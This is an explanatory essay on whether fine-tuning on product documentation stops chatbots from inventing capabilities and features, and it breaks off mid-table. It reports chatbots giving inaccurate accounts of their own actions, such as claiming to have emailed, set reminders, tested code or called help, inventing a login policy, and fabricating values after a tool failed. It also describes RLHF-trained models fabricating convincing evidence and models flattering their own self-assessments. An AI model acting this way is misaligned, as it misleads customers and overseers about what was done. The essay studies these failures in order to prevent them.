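# Fine-tuning as a remedy for chatbots that invent capabilities and product features

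## Invented capabilities and features, and the case for fine-tuning

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Others answer customers' questions about one product, on a company's website or through its support address. A chatbot's false answers usually read as well as its true ones, and a fluent false answer is commonly called a hallucination.

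Two kinds of hallucination cause particular trouble for companies whose chatbots talk to customers. A *hallucinated capability* is a chatbot's false claim that it can do, is doing or has done something, for example that it has just emailed an invoice. A *hallucinated feature* is a chatbot's false claim that a product has some function, setting, price or policy. The facts involved are mundane, and someone at the company could usually look them up in a minute. This is why some propose *fine-tuning* the model, or training it further, on the product's own documentation.

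Whether anyone is in a position to try this depends on whose chatbot is wrong about whose product.

### A chatbot wrong about itself

Anthropic acknowledges this problem in *Claude is producing links that don’t work*, an undated help page for customers whose chatbot has given them dead links or claimed to have sent emails. Anthropic explains that Claude, in trying to be helpful, can "hallucinate its capabilities". It has no access to email, word processors or file transfers unless someone has explicitly integrated them.

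A chatbot can also give false information about itself. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a viral video in which ChatGPT's voice mode wrongly insists that the word "seventeen" contains three e's. In the same conversation, the chatbot also said its underlying model was GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to the video's maker that the voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can hand a question to a stronger model but had not done so in the video. By the definitions above, this second error is a hallucinated feature of ChatGPT itself.

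### A company's chatbot wrong about the company's product

Tiernan Ray, a journalist at the technology site ZDNET, found that OpenAI's own support chatbot described a way to report bugs from inside the ChatGPT app, a function the app did not have. Ray noted that the chatbot was better informed in more recent chats. The case is striking because OpenAI made the model, the app and the help pages, so it had every means of getting the answer right. OpenAI also tests its support system. By its account, support staff flag strong and weak answers, which become automatic tests that run continuously on the live service.

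The best-known example comes from Anysphere, the startup behind the coding assistant Cursor. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that in April 2025, Cursor began logging customers out when they switched between devices. People who wrote to support got an email from "Sam" saying the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a chatbot, and it had invented the policy when customers asked about a fault that the company itself did not yet understand. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised on Reddit and wrote that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts, but by then some users had already reported cancelling.

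Air Canada's chatbot is the standard legal example, though it is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after the trip. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the false policy as an AI fabrication. But Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, and the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a badly written scripted reply would fit the record just as well.

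A German case has a fuller technical record. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic treatment company whose website chatbot had said its two managing doctors held specialist qualifications they did not have. In April 2025 the chatbot answered three questions with three different specialist titles, two of which do not exist in Germany. The company told the court that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on texts in a vector database (a store that software can search by similarity of meaning), such as the company's web pages and FAQ. The association did not concede this, but both sides agreed that the texts contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications. After the complaint, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), and a filter that removed the word from the answers.

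### A general chatbot wrong about someone else's product

Soundslice is a web service for musicians that can turn photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025), co-founder Adrian Holovaty describes finding odd uploads in the error logs. They were screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters. He was baffled for weeks, until he experimented with ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import their tablature there to hear it. Soundslice had never supported that format. The numbers were small, around five to ten images a day for a month or two, according to figures Holovaty gave the news site 404 Media, which PC Gamer repeated. Still, each image probably came from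 a new user who wrongly expected the import to work.

Soundslice decided to build the importer. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Willison (2025) comments that this was easier than persuading OpenAI to patch ChatGPT. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but wondered whether a company should develop features in response to misinformation.

404 Media later had a similar problem. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (October 2026) reports that the newsroom had received dozens of apparently AI-written messages over several months, and that its staff reviewed a few conversations in which ChatGPT had suggested the outlet to people who wanted technical help. Nobody has estimated how often this happens.

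Soundslice can't fine-tune ChatGPT itself, because OpenAI controls the model. OpenAI could in principle train ChatGPT on the documentation of every product its users ask about, but that is a far larger project than supporters of fine-tuning usually have in mind. Fine-tuning makes most sense for a company that runs its own chatbot, on a model it owns or on one whose supplier lets customers train a private copy.

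### Who answers for the chatbot

Courts have mostly held the company that runs the chatbot responsible for these errors. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" that the airline's chatbot might be responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the German chatbot's answers as the company's own commercial conduct. It took the fact that the company later fixed the chatbot easily as evidence that the company had been in control all along, though it allowed an appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the two rulings as early signs that judges will hold chatbot answers to the same standard as static web pages. In June 2026 a Munich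 court went further and held that the AI summaries in Google's search results are Google's own words (Stanciuc, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, 2026). In China, however, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a student's claim over a chatbot that had promised 100,000 yuan if its information about a university campus proved wrong (Cai, *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*). The student had shown no actual harm, and the provider had displayed warnings and built in safeguards. Where the test is reasonable care, then, a company's choice of remedy can matter in court.

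### How a model answers, and what fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers in it, its *weights*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

p(next token | all tokens so far; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it to the text and runs the formula again until the answer is complete. The weights contain no list of facts with sources and dates. A model answers "Lisbon" to a question about the capital of Portugal because its weights make "Lisbon" a very probable continuation. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights alone, without a document to draw on. The model uses the same procedure to describe a menu whether or not the menu exists.

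Training is what sets the weights. For each token in a training text, the training software looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows, and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a token the model gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a token it gave a probability of one in a hundred. The software then shifts the weights slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. A company that wants its own version starts with a model that has already been trained, called the *base model*, and continues the same process on texts it chooses.

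Those texts can take two forms. In *continued pretraining* (sometimes called mid-training or unsupervised fine-tuning), they are plain documents, such as help pages, and the model is trained to predict each next word. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they are pairs of a prompt and a desired answer, and the model is usually trained to predict only the words of the answer. A help page on exporting files could be used unchanged for continued pretraining, but a person or another model would have to turn it into questions and answers for supervised fine-tuning.

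Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive, so many companies use a cheaper form of fine-tuning known as *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it was and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B and A. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. The added matrices are small enough to store separately and remove later, but while they are in place they affect every answer, including answers to questions unrelated to the product.

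A company can also leave the weights alone and change what the model reads. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator of a chatbot places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. *Retrieval* means searching a store of documents for passages that bear on the question and placing them in the model's input. With both in use, the model computes

p(answer | system prompt, passages, question; θ)

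Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, θ, which no one can read as text. The system prompt and retrieval change the model's input, which anyone with access can read and correct before checking the next answer. Supplying text also makes *grounding* possible, which means basing an answer on text supplied with the question so that a person or a program can compare the two.

### Why a tool belongs to the deployment

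A language model produces only text. When a chatbot searches the web or sends an email, other software carries out the action. The operator's program describes the available tools in the model's input. If the model's output contains a request in the agreed format ("search the web for tomorrow's weather in Oslo"), the program runs the search and adds the results to the input, and the model continues from there. Without that program, the model can still write the request, or a sentence announcing that the search is under way, but no search happens.

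So the same model can be right about its abilities in one product and wrong in another. Suppose one company offers a model in a chat app with web search, and another company uses the same model on a support page with no tools. If a visitor asks whether the chatbot can look something up online, "yes" is true in the app and false on the support page, although the weights are identical. The chatbot's abilities can also change within one product, if the user switches search off or the operator adds an email tool.

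A true statement about a chatbot's capability has to specify the model and the deployment. Anthropic's help page ties Claude's abilities to what someone has explicitly integrated, and OpenAI decides which model ChatGPT's voice mode runs on and when it hands over to a stronger one. Hallucinated product features are different, because whether Cursor allows two devices depends on the product and the date, not on which chatbot answers.

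### An imaginary note-taking app

Jotter, an invented note-taking app, serves as an example here. Its documentation contains 400 *product facts*, meaning statements about the product that are true at a given date, such as how to restore a deleted note, how much storage the free plan includes and how to share a notebook. Two of these facts are that Jotter exports notes to PDF and that it has an offline mode. Jotter cannot export to Excel, but the documentation doesn't mention this, since manuals seldom list what a product lacks. Some months after launch, the company withdraws the offline mode.

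Jotter's website has a support chatbot that runs on a bought-in base model. It can answer questions, but it has no tools, so it can neither send email nor touch a customer's account. Customers put the following to it:

- "Can I export my notes to PDF?" The documentation contains the answer, which is yes.
- "Can I export them to Excel?" The answer is no, and no product fact covers it. A careful chatbot could reply that the documentation mentions no such export. This is a form of *abstention*, which means saying that one does not know, or that the documentation does not say.
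- "Does it work on a plane?" The right answer is yes until the day the offline mode goes, and no from then on.
- "Could you email me these instructions?" The right answer depends on the chatbot's tools, and here it is no.

Before any remedy, the base model might answer yes to all four, politely and with step-by-step instructions for the Excel export.

### The case for fine-tuning

Put as an argument, the proposal to train Jotter's chatbot on Jotter's documentation has six premises.

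1. **The inventions come from missing facts.** The base model has seen a great deal of text about note-taking apps in general and little or nothing about Jotter. Its answers describe a typical app because it has no facts about this one.

2. **Training on the documentation supplies those facts.** After fine-tuning on the help pages, or on questions and answers made from them, the 400 product facts are part of the model's parametric knowledge. It can use them however a customer words the question.

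3. **A model that has the facts stops inventing.** It answers correctly where the documentation has an answer, and it abstains or says no where the documentation has none. The Excel question belongs here.

4. **The model loses nothing important in the process.** Later training can cause *forgetting*, the loss of facts or skills that a model had before. The premise is that any such loss is small, and that the chatbot still writes clearly, follows instructions and declines improper requests as well as it did.

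5. **The company can keep the model current.** When the offline mode goes, another round of training replaces the old answer with the new one, at a price and a speed that suit a product with regular updates.

6. **Someone can check what the model has learned.** Before release, the company can establish which of the 400 facts the model now has, which it has garbled, and what it says about everything else.

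The conclusion is that a company whose chatbot invents capabilities or features should fine-tune it on the documentation.

The first three premises together amount to the claim that the method works, and all three must hold. If the inventions have some other cause, supplying facts won't fix them, however well the model absorbs those facts. Premise 3 is also stronger than premise 2. A model could state all 400 facts perfectly and still answer yes about Excel, because none of the 400 is about Excel. The last three premises concern whether the method is practical for a company, and they can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A training run that costs a few hundred dollars and takes an afternoon may be practical for a product that changes once a year but not for one that changes every week.

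The conclusion could also mean either that fine-tuning is enough, so the company can then run the chatbot with no documentation in its input, or that fine-tuning is one of several useful measures. The second, weaker claim is easier to defend, but it is less helpful to a company with a limited budget that must decide where to start.

Either way, Jotter could supply its documentation with each question instead of fine-tuning the model. At 25 words apiece, 400 facts come to about 10,000 words. The company would have to send all of them to the model with every question, or run a search that picks out the right passage and sometimes misses it. A model with the facts in its weights would need neither, which is a large part of what attracts people to fine-tuning. Whether this advantage is worth having depends on how many inventions each method prevents, what it damages, how quickly it can follow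 a change in the product, and how easily anyone can check the answers.

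## Why chatbots claim abilities they lack

The case for fine-tuning assumes that chatbots invent things because they lack facts about the product. This is plausible for the PDF question about Jotter, which the documentation answers. The request to email the instructions is different, because Jotter's product facts don't describe the chatbot on its website. In that case, the model lacks a *limit*, a statement of what it cannot do in this deployment.

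Even a complete list of limits might not be enough. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software), has separate error categories for overestimating what a tool can do and for reporting an action that isn't in the agent's log. An accurate list of tools could correct the first error, but it would do less for an agent that reports sending an email when no email appears in the log.

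Besides missing facts, researchers have proposed several causes for chatbots' false claims of ability. The operator may give the model a role without stating the role's limits. The model may describe itself using what its training texts say about AI assistants in general. Its training may also have rewarded answers that seem helpful. These causes can act together, and the quality of the evidence for them varies widely.

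### A role with no stated limits

A developer describes a typical case in *Prompting Assistants leads to more non-truths around capabilities*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. The developer had set up a "Career Counselor" chatbot and told it to discuss a client's goals and then list suitable jobs. When the developer had to leave, the chatbot promised to research openings in the meantime and get in touch. Three days later it was still promising to post an update. It didn't say that it couldn't search job postings until the developer voiced doubts.

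Lee (2026) studied claims like these in situations where somebody needs protection. The paper's title, *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, is Lee's term for a model in a protective role claiming a real-world action it cannot perform, such as calling paramedics. The system prompt gave each model a role, such as assistant at a water park, but did not say what the role allowed it to do. Lee ran 17 scenarios 100 times on each of eight models, for a total of 13,600 sessions.

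Most of the scenarios were quarrels in public places. Two disputes at a water park, one over unwanted touching and the other over a poolside spot, ended in injuries. At a bar, a customer's forehead was cut by a bottle, and at a park, somebody's dog injured a visitor's hand. Nobody was hurt in the disputes over a table at a restaurant and a book at a library. Each of these six situations had two versions, one in which a single person told the model what had happened and asked for help, and another in which the parties argued in front of the model in real time.

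Lee counted a reply as a false claim if the model presented itself as carrying out, or able to carry out, an action it couldn't perform. "I'll call the police" and "I can help contact venue management" both counted, as did even requests for permission, such as "do you want me to call the staff?" A reply did not count if it sent the person to real staff and used "we" only for those staff. An automatic classifier labeled the replies first, but it agreed with the human labels only about 70 to 95% of the time, so two people recoded everything by hand. They agreed on 98% of the labels, then resolved the remaining disagreements.

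The table gives the average percentage of sessions with a false claim. The first two columns of figures cover the six quarrels in public places. The last covers two live disputes between violent partners, which Lee added for comparison.

| Model | One person's account | Live dispute | Live dispute between partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.3 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
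| GPT-5.6 | 16.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.3 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 71.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.8 | 47.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48.3 | 98.0 | 28.5 |
| Mistral Large | 4.0 | 80.5 | 5.5 |

All eight models made more false claims in live disputes than when one person asked for help. Live disputes are unusual input for a chatbot, but requests from one person can also produce high rates. When one person described the quarrel over the poolside spot, GPT-5.6 made a false claim in 95 out of 100 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57. In each of the other five accounts, neither model made one in more than 2 sessions.

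The seriousness of the situation did not predict how often models made false claims. In the live argument over a restaurant table, five of the eight models made a false claim in every session. The partner scenarios were much more violent, and one involved a bladed weapon and a head injury. Yet no model made false claims in more than 40% of sessions in any of them, and all eight made none when one partner gave an account alone.

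### Other explanations for Lee's results

Lee's explanation has two parts. First, the model infers its abilities from its role. A real assistant at a water park could summon security, so the model says that it will. Second, models are trained to help everywhere, but only a few well-known areas of risk come with training on what to do when they cannot act. These areas include partner violence, where models have learned to refer people to crisis lines, but not quarrels over a sunbed. Lee presents this as an interpretation that fits the results; the study did not test it.

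Some of the data support the idea that a trained habit of referring people to crisis lines takes the place of false claims. When one partner described the violence, every model referred the person to a crisis line in 76 to 100% of sessions. But these referrals mostly disappeared in the live disputes between partners. Five models never mentioned a crisis line in the dispute with the bladed weapon, and none did so in more than 8% of sessions in the other. Yet false claims stayed rare. The models may have fallen back on other trained responses, such as urging medical care, which was so common everywhere that Lee did not code it. Still, crisis-line referrals were missing from many of the sessions where the habit should have been most visible.

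The setting may matter more than the training. Water parks and bars have staff and security, and Lee acknowledges that some real assistants can alert them. A couple's quarrel involves no staff for a model to speak for, so a model that infers its abilities from the setting would make fewer false claims about them there, even without special training.

Another possibility is that the models were continuing a scene. In one scenario, a cabin crew member spills coffee on a passenger and turns for help to the model, which has the role of a flight attendant's assistant. Grok 4.5 made false claims in all 100 of these sessions, narrating how it applied a cold compress, but in none of the sessions where a passenger simply reported a burn. Lee interprets this as deliberate simulation, unlike the other models' errors, but the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. A dispute with several speakers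 looks like a script, and Lee's live disputes also included an instruction about the format of the reply. Lee points out that the same instruction produced few false claims in the partner disputes, so the format is not enough by itself, but it could still contribute. Each scenario also had only one wording, so some of the differences may be due to phrasing.

Lee recommends that companies state the limits of a chatbot's role, but did not test whether this works. Lee treats the partner scenarios as proof that it can work, but any guidance about partner violence came from the models' earlier training, not from a limit in the prompt.

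Whichever explanation is right, product documentation has little to do with these false claims. A water park's handbook might correctly state that staff call an ambulance after an injury, without specifying what the chatbot can do.

### Telling a model about its limits

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that Lee's study lacks, using calmer requests such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. The researchers put 293 requests to four small open-weight models. When the models had no tools and no information about their limits, 45.9% of replies failed. Of all replies, 37.2% promised something that could not happen and 8.7% claimed that it already had. Failures fell to 25.0% when the researchers added a few sentences to the system prompt explaining, among other things, that the model runs only when the user writes and cannot contact anyone.

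A missing limit therefore seems to cause a good part of the problem, at least in small models. It can't be the only cause, because a quarter of the replies failed even when the model could see the limit. The exact failure rates are uncertain because the automatic checker tended to flag acceptable replies, but by the most cautious count, the rate without the limit is still at least 31.5%. The drop in failures is more reliable than either rate, since the same checker graded both versions.

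Tang and colleagues also tested a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. When it had no tools and was told nothing about its limits, it failed in only 4.4% of replies. In 5,860 replies across all conditions, it never claimed to have taken an action it had not taken. It had been told no more about its limits than the small models had, so the difference probably comes from training. However, GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge in this study, so it graded its own replies.

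These low rates are hard to reconcile with Lee's results, in which some of the strongest models made false claims in nearly every live dispute. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Lee counts an offer to call the staff as a false claim, while Tang and colleagues record offers separately from failures. The requests also differ, because a person who wants a reminder is not hurt or frightened, and nobody is shouting. A company that tests its chatbot only on calm requests could miss these false claims.

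Another experiment bears on the premise more directly, because the model never had the fact it needed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a company's internal system could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to look up each value with a tool that the researchers had set up never to return anything usable. They counted a reply as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's result didn't support, or declined and gave a made-up reason. By this definition, 14.1% of replies to the 688 questions in the main analysis were dishonest.

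The rate of dishonest replies depended heavily on how the tool failed. When it reported an error, no replies were dishonest. When it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% were. So a model that lacks a fact does not have to invent one, and it may report the gap accurately if something in its input marks it. Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate to 0.87% by adding one sentence that required the model to state whether the lookup had succeeded before answering.

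### What a model can report about itself

A support chatbot that says it can search the web may be giving a fair description of AI assistants in general. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how far models' statements about themselves are about the particular model making them. They used nine existing tests of behaviour and 12 model configurations from six companies. In one test, a user disputes a correct answer to an exam question, and the researchers measure how often the model gives way in each subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

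With only a description of the situation, the models scored 0.04 on average, which is close to useless. When they could see the exact test questions, they scored 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar asked instead about "capable AI agents in general", the score was 0.28, a difference small enough to be chance. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better still, at 0.35. The models' answers fitted their own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25, a gap that should have been clearly larger if each model had private access to its own tendencies. The strongest models showed no detectable advantage in describing themselves.

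The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from the many texts about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for tracking its own habits. This would explain why the general question worked as well as the personal one. Their tests concern tendencies such as giving way or lying under pressure, not whether a chatbot has an email tool, so applying the result to tools is an inference, but a reasonable one. Many assistants can now search the web and send messages, so a description of a typical assistant will often be wrong about a support chatbot with no tools.

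They also tried to train self-knowledge into four models by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records. On categories left out of the training, Llama-3.3-70B's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training. The gains were also narrow. In a separate experiment, the same base model was trained to predict details of its next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its ability to predict its general tendencies hardly changed.

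Statements about a chatbot's tools avoid part of this difficulty. "This chatbot cannot send email" stays true until the operator adds an email tool, even if training changes the model's habits. A company could therefore teach this statement much as it would a product fact, although ordinary product documentation is unlikely to include it.

Models also misjudge their own skill. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models, before they attempted each of 1,140 programming tasks, how likely they were to solve it. They warned the models in the prompt that a failure would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't.

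Experiencing failure helped only some models. In a second experiment, with 512 runs, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row. Correct code earned a dollar and wrong code cost a dollar, and the researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only around half of the contracts and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. In a third experiment, which used 499 longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. All of these models are at least a year old, so the exact results may not apply to current ones.

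The models in these experiments could see the task, so their overconfidence did not come from a missing description of it. A support chatbot that offers to diagnose a sync problem may likewise overestimate its chances of success, even with the right help page in its input.

### Users' assumptions and the reward for agreeing

Users often assume the ability first, and the chatbot only has to agree. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such assumptions in a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and had no tools, so it couldn't open web pages or run code. It also kept no memory between conversations. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations about Python programming, then had people check the likely cases. In 450 conversations,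 a user seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do. The most common expectation, in 221 conversations, was that it could read a web page. Users also treated it as a calculator (85) or expected it to run code (84) or produce images and other non-text output (62).

The chatbot explicitly said it couldn't do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations. In some of the others, it falsely claimed to have done what the user asked. One user asked for a reminder to make a phone call in two days, and the chatbot replied that it had set one for 2pm. Another asked it to test some code if it could, and it claimed that the code had been "tested against another website to ensure functionality".

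Explicit refusals were most common when users wanted images or other non-text output (62.9%) and much rarer when they wanted the chatbot to read a web page (25.3%). O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a text-only chatbot can't easily fake a picture but can easily make up a summary of a page. The comparison is rough because they searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which misses gentler corrections, and their labelling rules probably inflated the refusal rate for images. The models are also old. The pattern is still worrying for companies, because users are less likely to be corrected when a false answer is hard to spot.

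Training may encourage chatbots to claim abilities they lack. Companies commonly have people rate or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters prefer a confident yes to an accurate no, the model learns to say yes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives examples in which a model trained this way became better at fabricating evidence for a wrong answer, and human evaluators found its arguments convincing.

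*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests whether an assistant disregards the truth when advising a customer who wants a particular product feature. The researchers told the assistant that the product had the feature, told it that the product did not, or left the matter open, and then compared its claims with what it had been told. They found that training on human feedback can make assistants more prone to statements that disregard the truth. The design separates ignorance from indifference to the truth. If an assistant recommends a feature it has been told is absent, a missing fact is not the cause, and more documentation would not obviously help.

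Engagement could be another incentive. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All 19 had received messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient, and conversations tended to last longer after such messages. The sample is small and includes only people who reported harm, so it can't show how common these claims are, and the messages may not be what kept people talking. But a company that trained its model to prolong conversations could unintentionally reward false claims.

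### What documentation could and could not correct

Documentation is most likely to help when the answer is a stable fact about the product that someone has written down. Jotter's PDF export is one example. Soundslice is another, since a list of supported formats would at least have given ChatGPT the right information. The premise is reasonable for errors like these, but it is still unclear whether a model reliably learns such facts from training.

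A help page on how many devices a subscription covers might have contradicted the login policy that Cursor's chatbot invented, but no page could have explained the logouts, because the company had not yet found the bug behind them. An honest answer would have been that the cause was unknown, and a model doesn't learn to say this just by learning more facts.

Jotter's Excel question is also difficult, because the documentation does not mention Excel. A tool that finds nothing can return an error, and the model in Sethi and colleagues' experiment handled errors well. A model answering from its weights gets no message that the fact it needs was never in the training texts.

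Preventing false claims about what the chatbot can do requires a different kind of document, one about the chatbot itself. Someone at Jotter would have to write that the chatbot has no email tool, then either put this in the system prompt or train the model on it. Training on ordinary help pages could even make the problem worse, because they are often written in the company's voice ("we'll email you a receipt") and the model might repeat the promise as its own. None of these researchers tested this, but Lee noticed that replies using "we" for a venue's staff came close to claiming an action as the chatbot's own.

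Documentation is least able to fix a chatbot's false claims that it has already acted. Whether Jotter's chatbot has just sent an email is a fact about one conversation, so no document written beforehand can contain it. The operator can check the chatbot's claim against the record of what the software did before showing the claim to the customer.

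## What a model learns from product documentation

The second premise of the case for fine-tuning is that a model trained on the documentation learns facts, such as those about Jotter's PDF export, and can use them however a customer words the question. How far this holds depends heavily on how the training data presents them.

### From a help page to training data

Suppose Jotter's help page on exporting consists of three sentences: "Jotter exports notes to PDF. Open the note, choose Share, then Export. Free accounts can export 20 notes at a time."

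The option that takes the least work is continued pretraining on the page as it stands, which *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), an early comparison of ways to teach models new facts, treats as a plain continuation of the model's original training. If the page consists of the tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum

loss(page) = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}; θ), for t from 1 to T

After "Jotter exports notes to", the base model might give "PDF" a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.6. Training lowers the total penalty across every token on the page, so some of the training goes into predicting words such as "Open" and "the", which contain no product facts.

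Supervised fine-tuning needs question-answer pairs instead. One pair might have the prompt "Can I save a note as a PDF?" and the desired answer "Yes. Open the note, choose Share, then Export." With q for the question and a₁ to a_n for the tokens of the answer, the loss that *KnowTuning* (2024) gives for this kind of training is

loss(pair) = −Σ log p(a_j | q, a₁, …, a_{j−1}; θ), for j from 1 to n

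The question appears only to the right of the conditioning bar, so training teaches the model only to produce an answer when given the kind of question customers ask.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, explains how to put such pairs in a file, one per line. It recommends starting with 50 well-made examples and adding more if they help. Fifty examples may be enough to teach a tone or a format, but with one fact each they would cover only an eighth of Jotter's 400 product facts.

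A company can also expand the text before training on it, either by paraphrasing the page many times ("To turn a note into a PDF, go to Share and pick Export") or by having a language model write *synthetic documents*, new texts that use the same facts in different settings. One might be an imaginary support email, and another might explain that a free user with 50 notes has to run the export three times. The company then trains on the paraphrases or the synthetic documents with the first formula. Jotter's three sentences could grow into a thousand words this way without adding any information about the product.

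### Why a model can recite a sentence but fail the question

Extra wordings matter because the loss only measures how well the model predicts what follows a particular piece of text. Training on the help page makes "PDF" likely after "Jotter exports notes to". When a customer types "I need to hand in my notes as a PDF, is that possible?", the model has different text to continue, and the loss on the help page does not directly reward a correct answer. Some of the learning usually carries over, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

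*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) discusses two known ways that knowledge learned from documents can fail to carry over to users' questions. In the *reversal curse*, a model trained on "A is B" can't supply A when asked about B. A model that has learned to name PDF as Jotter's export format may therefore not mention Jotter when a user asks which note-taking apps make PDFs. In the *random access* problem, a model may be able to produce a fact from the middle of a long document when given the preceding text, but not when asked for the fact directly.

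Zhao and colleagues first tested the simplest method. They used LoRA to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 40 times over on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's original training data ended. The model then answered 11% of direct questions about the articles correctly. Similar training worked very well for teaching tone, however. When they trained separate copies to use ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, another model matched the replies to the tones with 96.3% accuracy.

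To find the reason for this gap, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned nearly 700 models on different kinds of data. They kept the amount of text per fact about the same, and used only test questions that the model answered correctly five times out of five when the information was in its input. Question-answer pairs were among the best training formats and encyclopedia-style articles among the worst. Pairs beat articles even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. The researchers have no simple explanation for this, since the two formats contained similar amounts of information and the articles looked more like the test.

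How much a model retains also depends on the task it practises. Jan, Ali and colleagues, in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, presented identical facts through different exercises. Models retained 48% of the facts after answering questions or filling in blanks, but only 17% after translating the text and 20% after converting it to JSON, a format for structured data. A likely reason is that a model translating a text can copy the fact from it and never has to produce the fact from memory.

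Most documentation consists of articles, so a company's existing files are in a poor format for fine-tuning a chatbot. The obvious next step is to turn them into questions.

### Commercial fine-tuning services in 2024

In 2024, a company that wanted to fine-tune a leading commercial model had to use the supplier's own service, which typically trained the model on pairs of prompts and answers. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's and Google's services could teach facts this way to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

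Wu and colleagues used four datasets. Two contained new facts, one from news reports of September 2024 and the other about made-up people with names like Falekefud Rabajevu. The other two replaced facts that the models already had. One contained medical guidelines that had recently changed, and the other used invented names for parts of scikit-learn, a popular programming library, so that `LogisticRegressionCV` became `CrossValidatedLogisticRegression`.

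Each model trained on the same pairs up to 30 times. The table gives the percentage of questions that the OpenAI models answered correctly afterwards.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
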